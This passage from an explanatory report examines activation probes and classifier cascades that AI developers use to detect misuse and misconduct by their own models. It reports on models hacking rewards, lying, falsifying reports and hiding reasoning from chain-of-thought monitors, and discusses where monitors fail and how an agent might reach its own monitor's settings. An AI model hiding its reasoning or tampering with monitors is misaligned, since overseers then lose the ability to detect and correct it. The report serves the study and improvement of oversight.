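| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
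| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The computation figures are consistent with each other. In the third system, the first stage took about 77% of the computation and passed on about 10% of traffic. Replacing that stage with a probe that uses almost no computation leaves 23% of 27.8, or 6.4. The probe passed on only 5.5% of traffic instead of about 10%, which reduces the total to 3.5, the figure in the last row.

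The evidence on security is weaker, because the last system's lead is based on testers finding only one vulnerability in it. If it were as easy to break as the first system, testers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also guarded different models, and the rewards and questions changed between some of the tests. Still, in an estimated 1,736 hours of effort, nobody found an attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions.

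The refusal rate in the last row comes from a shadow run in December 2025, in which the system scored live traffic without acting on it. Out of every million exchanges, it would have passed about 55,000 to the second stage and refused about 500 (0.05%). The run didn't measure how many of those 500 were harmful or how many harmful exchanges the system missed. The refusal rate is far below the 0.38% reported for Anthropic's original classifiers in 2025, but slightly above the rates of the two systems in the middle rows, which use more compute.

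OpenAI uses activation probes to look for misconduct by its own models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the probes as "Layer 0" of a system that monitors the company's internal traffic. The later layers are, in order, a model that reviews the activity, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and people. The probes check every token the monitored model generates, according to *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

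### Internal readouts and written reasoning

The usual way to monitor an agent is to have another model read what it does. Many models also write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they act, and a monitor can read that too. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) called this method promising but imperfect and potentially fragile. *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warned that technical and commercial pressures could make the method unavailable. It gives the example of process supervision, which rewards a model for good steps as well as good answers. This may make models safer, but it may also require training the written reasoning, which could make that reasoning less useful to a monitor.

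Recent reports suggest that AI models are already becoming harder to monitor. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey concludes that monitoring activations has become more urgent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind that post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

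These reports show that text is becoming a worse source of evidence. Direct comparisons have given mixed results on whether probes are better than text.

Goodfire reports that its probes detected reward hacking that monitors of written reasoning missed, and that the probes generalized well beyond their training data. Goodfire found a direction in activation space by comparing average activations on simple, synthetic code examples, then looked for the internet text that activated it most to see what it represented. One passage described computers designed to do well on a speed test rather than to be fast, and another described a map-making system that cheated by hiding information in its images. These passages make it unlikely that the direction only reflects a quirk of the code examples. The evidence comes from open models. Goodfire also sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial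 interest in the result.

In the lie-detection tests by Cooney and colleagues, a language model that read the written reasoning detected lies better than the probes did, although the tests included only lies that the reasoning revealed. OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* also found that a weak monitor caught more, and gained more from extra computing time, when it could read the reasoning. Asking the monitored model follow-up questions also helped. A developer with access to both activations and reasoning has good reason to use both, especially if they miss different cases.

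Probes may also become less reliable if written reasoning becomes less informative, because many of their labels come from text. A language model reads a transcript and judges whether the agent cheated, and a probe learns to predict that judgment. If agents stop writing down what they are doing, this method will label some cheating as honest work. Both the probe's training data and its test data will then contain wrong labels, so its test score will be unreliable. Developers could instead get labels from evidence outside the transcript, such as system logs, or from models deliberately trained to misbehave.

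### Reasons for caution

Real cases of serious misconduct by models are scarce, so measured detection rates are imprecise. If a probe catches 18 of 20 known incidents, its measured detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%. Developers can add simulated cases, but a probe's accuracy on those may not carry over to real ones, as the studies of changed inputs showed. Another option is to use detectors that need no labels. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selects individual neurons in open models as detectors of harmful text. These usually did better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so they may be most useful for finding the first cases to label.

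Long agent tasks, like long prompts, create more chances for false alarms. If a probe wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions, an agent that takes 500 actions has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. Keeping that chance at 1% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.002% per action. Little published evidence shows that probes can reach that rate and still catch misbehavior on long tasks. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues cut their recorded attacks to 20,000 tokens when they compared probe designs, while Goodfire notes that agent transcripts can run to millions. The AgentDecept probe missed most runs with falsified reports even at a threshold that allowed far more false alarms.

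Outsiders usually can't check a company's claims about its probes, such as a published detection rate, unless the company gives them access. They would need the probe, its threshold, the test data and the activations of a model whose weights the company keeps private.

A probe gives a score without an explanation, so a reviewer who sees "0.97" still has to read the transcript to find out what happened. The descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated from activations can help the reviewer decide where to look, but they are too unreliable to use as evidence.

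A probe is most useful in a cascade when a model's misconduct doesn't show in its text, but a second check that reads only text will tend to dismiss the probe's alarms in those cases. Anthropic's cascade partly avoids this problem because the probe's score still counts in the final decision. To catch hidden misconduct, though, the second check needs other evidence, such as system logs, the files the agent changed or a repeat of the task under different conditions. Otherwise the cascade may be no better at catching it than a text monitor.

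Readouts can also lose their value when developers train a model against them or when people design inputs to avoid them.

### Matching the action to the error rate

Some responses to an alarm do little harm when the alarm is false. The table extends the opening example of 100 harmful prompts in a million. It assumes 90% detection throughout, although lowering a single probe's false-positive rate would also lower detection.

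| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Response that may be reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 49,995 | 0.2% | Log the case or run a cheap automatic check |
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | Run a language-model review; have people read a sample |
| 0.05% | 90 | 500 | 15% | Have a person read every case; pause an agent until then |
| 0.009% | 90 | 90 | 50% | Block automatically, with a way to appeal |

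The last column is a judgement that depends on the consequences of acting on an alarm. At a false-positive rate of 1%, each true alarm comes with 111 false ones. Acting on every alarm is worthwhile only if the good done by one correct action outweighs the harm done by 111 mistaken ones.

Logging is the easiest response to justify, since its main drawbacks are storage use and privacy risk. Developers can also use logged scores to investigate incidents and find cases to label. Logging doesn't prevent anything by itself, so it makes sense as a first step for a new probe whose error rates on live traffic are still unknown.

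Having people review a random sample of alarms shows roughly how many are real. At five minutes each, reviewers would need about 840 hours to read all 10,089 alarms, but about 17 hours to read a sample of 200. The sample would contain about two real cases, which is enough to show that most alarms are false but too few to estimate precisely what share are real.

Sampling is much worse at finding what the probe missed. In the illustration, only ten of the nearly 990,000 unflagged prompts are harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 1% chance of including any of them. Reading cases just below the threshold may find more, but it will miss harmful cases with very low scores. To measure the miss rate, a developer has to run known harmful cases through the monitor and count how many it misses.

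A monitor that sends flagged cases to a second check can raise many false alarms and still be usable, because harmless cases continue normally once the second check clears them. But the second check can handle only so many cases. If an update to the underlying model raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 15%, as happened in one of Shire and Kim's tests, the number of cases to review rises fifteenfold. A team whose reviewers can handle 20,000 cases a day may then have 150,000, so it needs to decide in advance which ones to drop.

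Pausing suits agents whose next action is hard to undo, such as a payment or a deletion. Suppose a review takes 30 seconds and the probe wrongly flags 1% of actions. These false alarms add an average delay of only 0.3 seconds per action, but an agent that takes 500 actions will stop needlessly about five times. That may be acceptable in an overnight task but annoying when a user is watching. Pausing only before risky actions reduces these interruptions without changing the probe.

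Automatic blocking needs the strongest evidence, but the acceptable error rate still depends on how serious the harm is and how a mistake affects the user. Anthropic's system would refuse about 500 exchanges in a million. If only 100 in a million were harmful, at least 400 of those refusals would be mistakes. A company could reasonably accept this when the harm is a weapon that could kill many people and a mistake leaves one question unanswered. The same share of mistakes would be much harder to defend if each alarm suspended a user's account.

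### What a developer should be able to show

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The primer notes that many monitoring methods are new and that their limits are poorly understood. A developer who relies on a probe should therefore be able to support specific claims about it.

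Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, has proposed six such claims for monitors of AI agents inside the companies that build them (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*). The first three are that the monitors cover every internal use of the models, would detect an agent operating without authorisation, and are trusted.

A developer who installs a probe on the main model should also know its coverage, including what share of all tokens it scores, which tools and adapters it leaves out, and what happens when it crashes. The developer should measure the probe again for each new version of the model, at the threshold in use.

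Evidence that a monitoring system catches what it should needs to come from testing the whole system in realistic conditions. If a probe catches 95% of cases and a reviewer confirms 90% of those, together they catch about 86%. If a person then reads only half of the confirmed cases in time, the figure falls to about 43%. A high AUROC for the probe would not show these losses.

To trust the monitor, the developer should be able to say who can change the probe, its threshold and its logs, and whether the monitored agent can. An agent that writes code for the company might have access to all three. The later stages of a cascade need the same scrutiny, particularly because a reviewer built from the model it monitors may share that model's faults, and monika_j and Hobbhahn note that companies often build monitors from their own internal models.

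Apollo proposes to address the problem of outside access by having independent evaluators work inside the AI company and test its claims. It has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. OpenAI lists three kinds of tests of its own: recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the monitors.

The number of test cases limits what evaluators can conclude about a monitor. If the monitor catches all 30 simulated incidents in a test, evaluators can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 10% of similar incidents. Lowering that figure to 1% requires about 300 incidents without a miss. Variations on a single scenario would not be independent tests, so evaluators should also report how many distinct kinds of misconduct the incidents cover.
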